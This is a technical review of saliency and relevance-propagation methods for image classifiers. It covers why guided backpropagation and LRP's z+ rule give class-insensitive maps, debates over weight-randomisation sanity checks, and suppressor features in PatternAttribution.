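The map from a trained network reproduces only part of the image. The network's first filters mostly respond to edges, so smooth patches activate few of them and disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. With each additional trained convolutional layer, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Loading trained weights into the dense layers as well made almost no difference, although those layers turn the features into class scores.

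Their explanation of this last result is less convincing. They compared the weights of two units in the first dense layer, found that the histograms looked very similar, and inferred that all units in that layer produce nearly the same map. But two units can have the same mix of weights in completely different positions.

The distances between maps are also stronger evidence against the two modified methods than in favor of the gradient. The gradient's maps differed greatly between classes even in a VGG-16 with random weights, whose classes mean nothing. A large distance can therefore come from noise or from evidence about the class.

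The same problem affects another test, in which Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The sensitivity map changed greatly and the other two maps hardly changed. But the experiment had no control in which an equally small change didn't affect the classification. If gradients are as unstable as the theory of shattered gradients suggests, such a change might have altered the sensitivity map just as much.

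### Why the z+ rule gives different classes the same map

Under the z+ rule, each unit divides its relevance into portions that are never negative. We can write the portions for a whole layer as a matrix $Z$, in which each column shows how one unit divides its relevance among the units below. Suppose a layer has two units above and two below:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

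Suppose all the relevance for one class is on the first upper unit, and all the relevance for another is on the second. If every layer uses this matrix, the relevance for the two classes soon becomes almost the same.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B | Difference in the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.09 |
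| 3 | 0.444, 0.556 | 0.417, 0.583 | 0.027 |

After ten layers, the difference is about 0.000006, and both classes have the pattern 3/7, 4/7. A class with a higher score gets more relevance in total, but this doesn't affect the map once software has rescaled the colours.

The product of the matrices approaches rank one, which means that its columns approach multiples of a single column $c$. A rank-one matrix has the form $c\gamma^\top$, so it turns any starting relevance $v$ into $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, which is $c$ multiplied by a number. The upper layers can therefore change only the number that multiplies the pattern $c$.

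Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for an infinite product of non-negative matrices if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the units they belong to share no inputs. Dense layers meet these conditions. In convolutional layers, distant units share no inputs, so convergence is local at first and spreads only as the filters of successive layers overlap.

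A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns were the same to within rounding error.

Negative portions can undo the convergence. Suppose the next layer in the example divides the first unit's relevance into portions of 2 and −1, and the second unit's into −1 and 2. It would turn (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) into (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.1, 1.1), which are easy to tell apart. The αβ rule with β above zero has negative portions, so the theorem doesn't apply, and experiments are needed to find out whether its maps converge.

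### Tests on three trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, using 200 validation images. For each image, they compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

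In one example on VGG-16, the z+ rule produced maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same image. After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, they differed by only 0.000371.

The methods fell into the same two groups when the researchers replaced VGG-16's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Some maps barely changed even after convolutional layers were randomised. With the z+ rule, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so the researchers also compared the original with the inverted map and reported the higher similarity. This is reasonable for testing whether the pattern changes, but a user who reads the signs would notice the reversal.

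To find out where the information disappears, they put two random sets of relevance values into an upper layer, propagated each set down, and measured the cosine similarity between the two at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the two sets have become multiples of each other. They repeated this with five random sets for each of the 200 images.

| Method | Do different starting values become alike? |
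|---|---|
| z+ rule | Yes, and among the fastest |
| α2β1 | Yes |
| α5β4 | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Deconvolution and guided backpropagation | Yes |
| LRP-0 | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative relevance kept apart | Yes |

Apart from α5β4, the methods marked "yes" generally reached a cosine of at least 0.99. With the z+ rule, the median cosine was above 0.999999 even for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. LRP-0 is an exception because it gives the same map as gradient × input in these networks. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance, but each affects the other when it passes through a negative weight. DeepLIFT also converged when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, which is good evidence that negative relevance prevents convergence.

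In convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each position. A high value shows that the relevance at a position always has the same pattern across the feature maps, but the total amount there may still depend on the class. The relevance could move from the cat to the dog while the cosine stayed near 1 everywhere.

Gu, Yang and Tresp had already reported the problem in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They used the z+ rule in every layer above the pixels and found that maps for the top three classes, and for a random group of ten classes, were almost identical on three networks. They attributed this to the ReLUs and pooling positions, which stay the same for every class and so let relevance reach the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation. Gradient maps are evidence for their view, because they depend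 on the same ReLUs and pooling positions but do change with the class.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test photographs contain only one kind of object, and because people can easily blame the network for an odd map. They also accept that the problem may not matter in some applications. For example, local details may be enough to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, because the scan contains little evidence for competing classes.

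### One explanation for both families

Nie and colleagues' theory covers guided backpropagation and the theorem about non-negative matrices covers LRP's z+ rule, but neither covers both. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a single explanation for both. They measure how closely a map resembles the image by the cosine similarity between the two, which they call input alignment.

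Guided backpropagation drops negative signals, and the z+ rule drops negative weights. Zheng and colleagues prove that both results align more closely with the activations of the layer below than the full gradient does. Nie and colleagues had already shown that the map approaches the image for a network with one random hidden layer. Zheng and colleagues show the same but require only that the filters point in every direction equally often.

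For deeper networks, they argue that alignment in one layer improves alignment in the next. If the backward signal already resembles a layer's activations, the final map will be closer to the image than it would be with an arbitrary signal. Their proof requires different units' weight vectors to be orthogonal and equal in length. A VGG-16 with random weights nearly meets this condition, but a trained one is further from it. When they replaced the gradient's rule layer by layer from the top, the map became steadily more like the image, especially in the random network.

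They also tested their theory against three others:

| Earlier theory | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation recovers the image if weights are normally distributed | Draw weights from a ring, or evenly between −1 and 1 | The ring worked as well as the normal distribution, the even spread much worse |
| Non-negative matrices make the map ignore upper layers | Set most upper weights to zero instead of randomising them | The map lost much of its content |
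| Large activations survive randomisation and keep the map stable | Start from only the largest or only the smallest active units | In higher layers, both gave nearly the same map |

These results fit the theory of Zheng and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence against the other theories than Zheng and colleagues suggest. The older proof shows that a normal distribution is sufficient, but it doesn't show that other distributions must fail. In the second test, Zheng and colleagues kept only 0.25 percent of the inputs to a dense layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. Deleting so many weights can leave units with no inputs, or none in common, and the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes such cases. That theorem would also predict the third result for the z+ rule, because a rank-one product gives the same pattern wherever the relevance starts.

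Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the information a network uses, rather than scores for the pixels. They therefore interpret a negative value as part of that information, not as evidence against the class. To test this idea, they fed guided backpropagation maps into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, in place of the original images, and measured how much the evidence for the class changed. The change was small for some images and large for others, and the network had classified the images with small changes correctly more often.

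This suggests that the maps retain information the network can use. But an edge drawing of the object might retain such information too, and the test did not include one. The new interpretation also gives up LRP's original aim of dividing one class's score among the pixels. If a map shows which parts of a photograph get through the network's filters, there is no reason to expect it to explain why the network chose a husky over a Shih-tzu.

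### How the LRP developers responded

The criticism concerns rules that the LRP developers had recommended. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), a chapter from the LRP group, still describes using the z+ rule in every hidden layer as an alternative default to composites, and lists the absence of negative relevance as an advantage.

Their practical solution was the composite, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues promoted as best practice. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by the LRP group, illustrates the difference with a network that estimates people's ages. After the switch to a composite, the map of a bald man marked his baldness as evidence for the age groups 0–2 and 60+, but against 25–32. The z+ rule could not have shown this if it had been applied throughout the network.

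Sixt and colleagues consider this only a partial fix. On VGG-16, the signals for different classes stay distinct in the three dense layers but start to converge in the convolutional layers below. This produces the coarse response Sixt and Landgraf described, in which changing the class only brightens or darkens whole regions. The age example fits this, since baldness and the chin are in different regions of the face.

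ResNet-50 benefits less. It has only one dense layer, and its last feature maps are 7 by 7 positions. A few 3 by 3 filters can mix relevance across the whole grid, so even the coarse regions become similar. A composite that works on VGG-16 may therefore fail on a network with a different design.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) also argues that some of the similarity is correct. If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, such as the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it, and a faithful map should leave it blank. The argument is about random weights, but it also applies to different classes. It explains why the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" are both blank on the same patch of sky, but not why both highlight the zebra.

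### Subtracting the other classes

Another remedy is to subtract what the maps of different classes have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, before the theory of convergence existed. Excitation backpropagation follows a random walk down the network, moving to each unit with a probability proportional to its positive contribution. The z+ rule divides relevance among units in the same proportions.

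To explain "elephant", they add an imaginary "non-elephant" unit whose weights are the elephant unit's weights with the signs reversed. They compute the portions for both units in the last hidden layer, subtract one from the other and propagate the difference down. Finally, they set negative values to zero.

In the 2-by-2 example, suppose "elephant" gets its positive contributions only from the first upper unit and "non-elephant" only from the second. After three layers, the ordinary elephant map is (0.444, 0.556), brighter at the second input. Subtracting the non-elephant map gives (0.027, −0.027). The contrastive map keeps only the positive part, (0.027, 0), so it marks only the first input. After ten layers, the difference is only 0.000006, but the map would look the same once rescaled for display.

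Contrastive maps can therefore differ greatly between two classes even if the underlying maps are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues object that this does not solve the convergence itself, and that more dense layers would make the maps insensitive to the class again. They are right, but a small difference between the underlying maps may still contain real information.

Gu and colleagues found some evidence that subtracting a second map makes LRP maps depend more on the class being explained. Their method, contrastive LRP, subtracts either the map for reversed weights or a map that spreads the same score over all other classes. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals whichever class was explained, but contrastive LRP highlighted only that class's animal.

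They also explained eight units in VGG-16's first dense layer for a photograph of a toyshop. The ordinary LRP maps were almost identical, while the contrastive maps marked different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. When they covered the patch that ranked highest in a unit's contrastive map, that unit's activation usually fell the most. Rounding errors could not have produced this result, which also shows that units in this layer can respond to different parts of an image even when their ordinary maps look the same.

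Contrastive LRP still produced similar maps for similar classes, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some class-specific maps made little sense. They also covered a 9-by-9 patch at each map's highest point in ImageNet photographs and measured how far the logit of the true class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
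| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16, although its maps hardly depend on the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method can succeed by finding it. Such tests can't show that a map explains one class rather than another.

A more recent approach starts the backward pass from a class's softmax probability instead of its logit. If a network gives "husky" a probability of 0.7 and two other breeds 0.2 and 0.1, the slopes of the husky probability with respect to the three logits are 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. The backward pass therefore automatically subtracts evidence for the other breeds, with more weight on the more probable one. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirms the value of this derivation but notes that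 all the results measure success by the class probability. A method that starts from the probability will almost inevitably beat one that starts from the logit on that measure.

### Clean maps or class-specific maps

Zhang and colleagues tested their maps in two ways that measure different qualities. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest point is on an object of the chosen class. For this test, the table includes only difficult photographs, in which the object is small and at least one other kind of object is present. In the other test, they drew a box around the bright part of the map and counted an error if it overlapped too little with the true box around the main object. All the results are for GoogleNet.

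| Method | Pointing, PASCAL VOC (% correct) | Pointing, COCO (% correct) | Box around main object, ImageNet (% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 42.6 | 19.4 | – |
| Gradient | 61.4 | 36.3 | 41.6 |
| Deconvolution, improved version | 49.4 | 27.9 | 41.6 |
| LRP | 50.2 | 32.7 | 57.8 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 60.4 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 72.3 | 48.3 | 57.0 |

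The contrastive maps were by far the best at pointing to the right object but among the worst at outlining the main one. They usually mark only the part that best distinguishes the class, such as an elephant's trunk. The ordinary maps cover more of the object and had the fewest errors in the box test.

The gradient beat both deconvolution and LRP in the pointing game, although both had beaten it in the 2015 removal test. But LRP may have been at a disadvantage. For most of the other methods, the backward pass started from a grid of class scores, which already shows roughly where the object is. Zhang and colleagues do not list LRP among the methods that used this grid. They ran the LRP developers' software and did not say which LRP rule they used.

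The same subtraction raised deconvolution from 49.4 to 67.7 percent on the difficult PASCAL photographs. Deconvolution maps must therefore carry some information about the class, even though they look nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues' claim that these maps are unrelated to the decision is too strong for trained networks.

Clean maps tend to be less class-specific because removing negative values removes both noise and information about the class. LRP-0 keeps all negative values, while the z+ rule discards them. Between these extremes, α5β4 converged less than α2β1 on VGG-16 but gave noisier maps. Nie and colleagues similarly found that, in trained networks, deconvolution maps were slightly more sensitive to the class but less clean than guided backpropagation maps.

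Composites and contrastive maps can be both readable and specific to a class, at least at the level of regions, so the trade-off is not strict. Still, it means the choice of method should depend on the photograph and the question. A smooth map that ignores the class may be enough to find the main object in a photograph that has only one. To learn why a network chose "zebra" for a photograph of a zebra beside an elephant, a user needs a map that changes with the class, and should compute it for both animals before trusting it.

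## What does it mean when a map survives random weights?

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains its decisions should change. Adebayo and colleagues made this a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The plain gradient passed, but guided backpropagation failed. LRP's developers replied that the test favors noisy maps and that a correct map should sometimes survive randomization.

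### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues divided Inception v3, a network for photographs, into 17 blocks. In the main version of the test, a cascade, they randomised the block that computes the logits, then the one below it as well, and so on down to the first filters. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to see how much a map depends on each layer. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

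They measured similarity in four ways: rank correlation of the signed values, rank correlation of the magnitudes, structural similarity (SSIM), and a comparison of edge directions in each part of the two maps. As a check, they compared the heatmaps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every average was within 0.005 of zero.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights changed. The guided backpropagation maps appeared not to change at all, but that claim is too strong because Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that produced them. The method's weakness doesn't depend on that code, since Nie and colleagues had separately shown that guided backpropagation reconstructs the image in a network with random weights.

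Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The maps from the trained network and from a network with random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so nobody could use such a map to find out whether the network had learned anything about bones.

With Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the magnitudes stayed high. But the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

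The study tested only one form of LRP, LRP-ε, on handwritten digits in an appendix. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 equals gradient × input, so the mixed result for gradient × input should carry over to LRP-0, but not to the z+ rule, which Sixt and colleagues tested later.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images instead of randomising the weights, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Their gradient maps differed greatly from those of a properly trained network. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive values to most of the digit, and a viewer might have accepted them as an explanation. In the gradient × input maps, many values changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see.

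### Where the surviving outline comes from

Multiplying by the image is enough to preserve an outline. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 10. Slopes of 2, −1, 1 and 1 give 0, 0, 5 and 10. Random slopes of 1, 3, −1 and −1 give 0, 0, −5 and −10. The magnitudes match, although every nonzero value has changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors in a similar experiment and found that the image dominated the result, especially when many of its pixels were zero.

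A method can therefore pass or fail depending on whether one compares signed maps or only magnitudes. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who found that their method passes the cascade with signed maps. They also cite studies in which the method did well or badly depending on the network and the task.

Edges can appear without any multiplication by the image. Take a row of six pixels with brightness 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1, and an untrained filter that multiplies the left pixel of each neighbouring pair by −1 and the right one by 2. The five responses are 5, 5, −3, 1 and 1. A ReLU switches off the third, and the score is the sum of the others. Each inner pixel belongs to two pairs, so its gradient is $2 - 1 = 1$ if both are active. At the step in brightness, one pair is inactive, so the gradients there are 2 and −1:

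| Pixel | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The gradient is flat except at the edge, even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues derived the same effect for a network with one 3-by-3 filter. The pattern of active units around a pixel determines its gradient, and this pattern changes at edges.

This may be why some maps do not become pure noise. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the SmoothGrad map of the bird changes into something like the output of a noisy edge detector. The textbook still describes this as a pass, and describes the test as a condition that any explanation method should meet.

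### Why a noisy map does well

Binder and colleagues replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Five of the six authors had co-written the original LRP paper, and they were defending methods that had done badly on the test. They accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change.

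They compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three trained networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. In the cascade, the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients changed more than guided backpropagation. In a removal test, they then replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each photograph with patches from a blurred copy and recorded the class probability. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better on this test than the three gradient methods.

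The conflict doesn't show which test is right. Removal tests can favour smooth maps, and guided backpropagation's success may only mean that it finds the main object. But Binder and colleagues also identify a specific fault in the randomisation test, which is that noise lowers the similarity score. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the same position in two maps, structural similarity is the product of two factors. One compares the patches' means and equals 1 when they are the same. The other measures how far the values in the two patches vary together:

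$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If we fix the means and variances and rule out negative covariance, the lowest similarity occurs when the covariance is zero.

Suppose the means are equal, both variances are 0.01 and $c$ is 0.0009. Patches that vary together perfectly have a similarity of 1. If the covariance is half as large, the similarity is 0.52, and if it is zero, only 0.04. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random numbers for every map would therefore get close to the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared distance, so changing the measure doesn't solve the problem.

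Unlike the random-number program, the gradient gives the same map each time for the same network and image, so running each method twice on the unchanged network would distinguish the two. But noise still makes the gradient's score hard to interpret. If tiny changes to a network or an image already scramble the map, a large change after randomisation is weak evidence of how well the map reflects what the network learned.

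### What the random layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of its behaviour intact. They kept VGG-16's first 12 layers, randomised the rest and computed LRP maps with a composite. The maps still showed the outline of a fish and the ball and flagstick on a golf course, but left the grass blank. The summed activations at layer 12, which don't depend on the layers above, showed a similar pattern. The surviving structure could therefore come from trained layers that the test had not yet randomised.

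In networks with skip connections, even the class scores (logits) may survive, because randomising a layer doesn't affect the signal that bypasses it. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated with their original values. LRP can separate the relevance that passes through the weighted layers from the relevance that passes through the skip connection. Only the part through the weighted layers changed greatly. Since more of the relevance passed through the skip connection, the whole map stayed much the same, as it should when the network's output does.

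Their most general argument concerns large activations. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 and another an activation of 1, and both feed a unit above whose weights we draw at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. The weaker unit can contribute as much as the stronger one only if its weight is at least ten times as large. More generally, let a group of $n_L$ activations each be at least $K$ times as large as any in a group of $n_S$. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group matches or exceeds it is at most

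$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With $K = 10$ and one unit in each group, this probability is about 3 percent. With 100 weak units against one strong one, it is 25 percent. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three networks and found them low. So the regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will probably still dominate the score, even though the score is now meaningless.

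The theorem covers one unit, and only examples support extending it to a deep network. Zheng and colleagues found evidence against this extension. Starting the backward pass from only the largest or only the smallest active units in higher layers gave nearly the same map.

Large activations also can't explain the whole difference between methods. The argument applies only to methods that give more relevance to units with larger positive contributions. Binder and colleagues prove that both the αβ rule and gradient × input do this, yet gradient × input maps changed more in the cascade. Something else must make LRP maps more stable, either less noise or the tendency of some LRP rules to ignore the upper layers.

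Randomizing the weights should change the signs in any case, because about half of the random weights are negative and so many strongly active units should now count against the class. Binder and colleagues agree that comparing magnitudes makes the test particularly unfair to maps whose signs carry meaning. This objection applies less to the z+ rule, which leaves negative contributions out of the map.

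They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They suggest leaving out relevance that passes through skip connections and pixels to which the remaining trained layers don't respond. Both corrections depend on the network's design, so they would make the test much less simple.

### Revised tests and a comparison on climate data

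Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revised tests. Two of the four authors had also worked on the reply by Binder and colleagues. Their Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Their Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies the test to satellite and aerial images, gives the formula as

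$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

where $\xi$ is the complexity of a map. If the complexity rises from 8 to 10, the score is 0.25. A negative score means that the trained network had the more complex map. *REPEAT* (2024) uses this version to check uncertainty estimates for explanations, because the original cascade takes so much computation.

Efficient MPRT removes the reward for producing unrelated noise, since a program that always returned noise would score near zero. The gradient may also lose some of its advantage, because its map is already noisy for the trained network. But a smooth z+ map that stays smooth would also score near zero. The test can also miss real changes. If the relevance moved from a cat to a dog and the map remained equally complex, the score would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely.

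Randomisation and removal tests also conflict outside photography. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) trained a dense and a convolutional network to recognise the decade of a global temperature map, using maps from climate simulations of the years 1920 to 2080. They scored several heatmap methods against random explanations. For both networks, the gradient, SmoothGrad and two related methods did better on randomisation, while LRP, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did better on faithfulness.

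The study comes from outside the group that invented LRP, but it isn't fully independent, since four of its five authors worked at the Technical University of Berlin, where part of that group is based. It also doesn't settle which test to trust, since one of its randomisation scores gives noisy methods a good score too. The preprint *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) defines this score as the average correlation between the original map and the maps from randomised networks. The results show that LRP and gradient × input can get similar results, which suggests that multiplying by the input matters more here than LRP's special rules.

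### Different paths, similar maps

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward calculations themselves instead of the finished maps. Its games turn a backward pass into a set of paths from the logit toward the pixels, each with a probability. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities of a path in the trained and the randomised network, the distance between the two calculations is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\text{paths}} \sqrt{P_A\,P_B}}$$

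The distance between the two networks' path probabilities is 0 if all the probabilities match and 1 if the networks have no paths in common. Suppose two paths lead to the same pixel, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before randomisation and 0.1 and 0.9 after it. The distance is $\sqrt{1 - 0.6} \approx 0.63$, but the pixel still receives all the visits, so the map is unchanged.

The distance jumped as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer, then levelled off near the value for two unrelated random networks, about 0.94 to 1.00. The heatmaps changed less completely. The table compares the maps of 565 ImageNet photographs before and after the researchers randomised every convolutional and dense layer. Zero means no similarity. The rank correlations use magnitudes, and edge similarity compares the directions of edges in the two maps.

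| Method | Rank correlation, VGG-16 | Edge similarity, VGG-16 | Rank correlation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.340 | 0.224 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 |
| LRP-γ | 0.092 | 0.370 | 0.254 |
| α2β1 | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.217 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | – |

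LRP-ε had the highest rank correlation on VGG-16, at 0.341. On ResNet-50, its correlation was about the same as those of LRP-γ and Integrated Gradients, and even the gradient had a correlation of 0.148. The researchers left ResNet-50's batch normalisation layers trained, so that network was not fully randomised.

KernelSHAP is a clear example of structure that comes from the image alone. It divides the photograph into patches along visible boundaries before it runs the network, so the patches keep their outlines whatever the weights are. This explains the edge similarity of 0.868. However, the patches' order of importance changes almost completely when the weights are randomized.

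For the αβ rule on VGG-16, the path distance is already 1 between two photographs of the same class in the same trained network, so a distance of 1 after randomisation can't show how much of the learned calculation has gone. The measure also ignores α and β, which determine how much weight each path carries in the map. Someone debugging a network sees only the map, and *Playing the Network Backward* accepts that a change in the paths does not make an insensitive map suitable for debugging.

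### Which failures count against a map?

Even exact contributions can fail a weight-randomization test that compares magnitudes. In a linear model, the contributions $w_p x_p$ tend to have larger magnitudes for bright pixels than for dark ones, so the maps from trained and random weights should share an outline. For gradient × input and LRP-0, a surviving outline doesn't refute the explanation, but the outline isn't evidence of what the network learned.

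A map's survival is stronger evidence against it when all the network's weights are random and the map still keeps its signs and fine detail. The learned features and original score are gone, so the map can reflect only the image and the network's design. The X-ray maps from guided backpropagation survive in this way. Such maps may still locate edges or objects, but they can't help anyone check how the network reached its decision.

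When only the upper layers are random, the resulting map should be compared with the map of the activations in the last trained layer. If those activations explain the similarity, it isn't a fault. Stronger evidence against the z+ rule comes from explaining two classes with the same trained network. The two maps are almost identical, and most of the objections from Binder and colleagues don't apply because the experiment involves no random weights or altered skip connections.

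If a map changes when the network's weights are randomized, that shows little more than that the map depends on the weights to some extent. For example, multiplying a gradient map by a fixed random pattern would leave the map just as sensitive to the weights, but would make it a worse guide to which pixels matter.

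## Do the maps mark the features the network uses?

Researchers check directly whether a heatmap marks the right pixels by building tasks in which they know the right answer in advance, but they do not all define the right answer the same way. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes features that carry information about the label from features that influence the trained model's output. These two sets of features can differ even in a model with two inputs.

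### A feature that only cancels noise

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, start from a linear model that recovers a quantity $y$ from two measurements. The first measurement contains $y$ plus some unrelated noise $d$, and the second contains only the noise:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

The model predicts $y$ perfectly because the subtraction removes the noise. The second input contains no information about $y$ by itself, but the model can't predict $y$ perfectly without it. Such a feature is called a suppressor.

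The gradient is (1, −1) for every input, so a sensitivity map marks both features equally. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation give the same result because the model has no ReLUs. LRP-0 gives $(y + d, -d)$. If $y = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3, and their relevances are 4 and −3. These add up to the score of 1, but the suppressor gets −3, and 3 of the first input's 4 units of relevance come from noise. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of LRP-0 maps to this. The noise cancels when the model adds the contributions, but it stays in the map because each input keeps its own value there.

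The z+ rule doesn't solve the problem in general, although it gives (1, 0) for the same inputs. If the noise enters the first measurement with the opposite sign, then $x_1 = y - d$ and the model adds the two inputs. With $y = 5$ and $d = 3$, the z+ rule gives 2 to the first input and 3 to the suppressor.

No rule that uses only the network and one image can always find the signal. Suppose $x_1 = 2y + d$ and $x_2 = y + d$. The best model is still $x_1 - x_2$, but inputs of 4 and 3 now come from $y = 1$ and $d = 2$. The model, inputs and score are the same as in the original example, so any such rule must produce the same map, even though the second input now carries part of the signal.

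PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the two methods that Kindermans and colleagues propose, therefore use training data as well. For each unit, they estimate a pattern $a$, which describes how the inputs vary with the unit's output:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

In the original example, the first input rises one for one with $y$ and the second doesn't vary with it, so the pattern is (1, 0). PatternNet runs the gradient's backward pass with patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution uses the product of weights and patterns, which is also (1, 0) here, so the suppressor gets zero attribution. In the modified example, the pattern is (2, 1) and the product is (2, −1). For units with a ReLU, both methods estimate one pattern from inputs that activate the unit and another from inputs that don't, because the weights need to cancel noise only when the unit is active.

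To test whether real networks resemble the linear example, Kindermans and colleagues estimated patterns for every unit of VGG-16. They subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and measured how well a linear formula could still predict the unit's output from the remainder. The better the estimate, the less accurate this prediction should be. In the higher layers, the weights were barely better than a random direction as an estimate of the signal's direction, while the learned patterns were much better. This suggests that much of what these units do is cancel noise.

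PatternAttribution also did best in a removal test, by a wide margin, with LRP-0 second. But a version with a single pattern per unit, which solves the linear example exactly, did worse than LRP-0 and beat only random order. So a method can handle the linear case correctly and still give poor maps of a deep network. The comparison left out the z+ rule and composites. Klaus-Robert Müller, one of LRP's developers, co-wrote the paper.

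### Is it a mistake to mark the suppressor?

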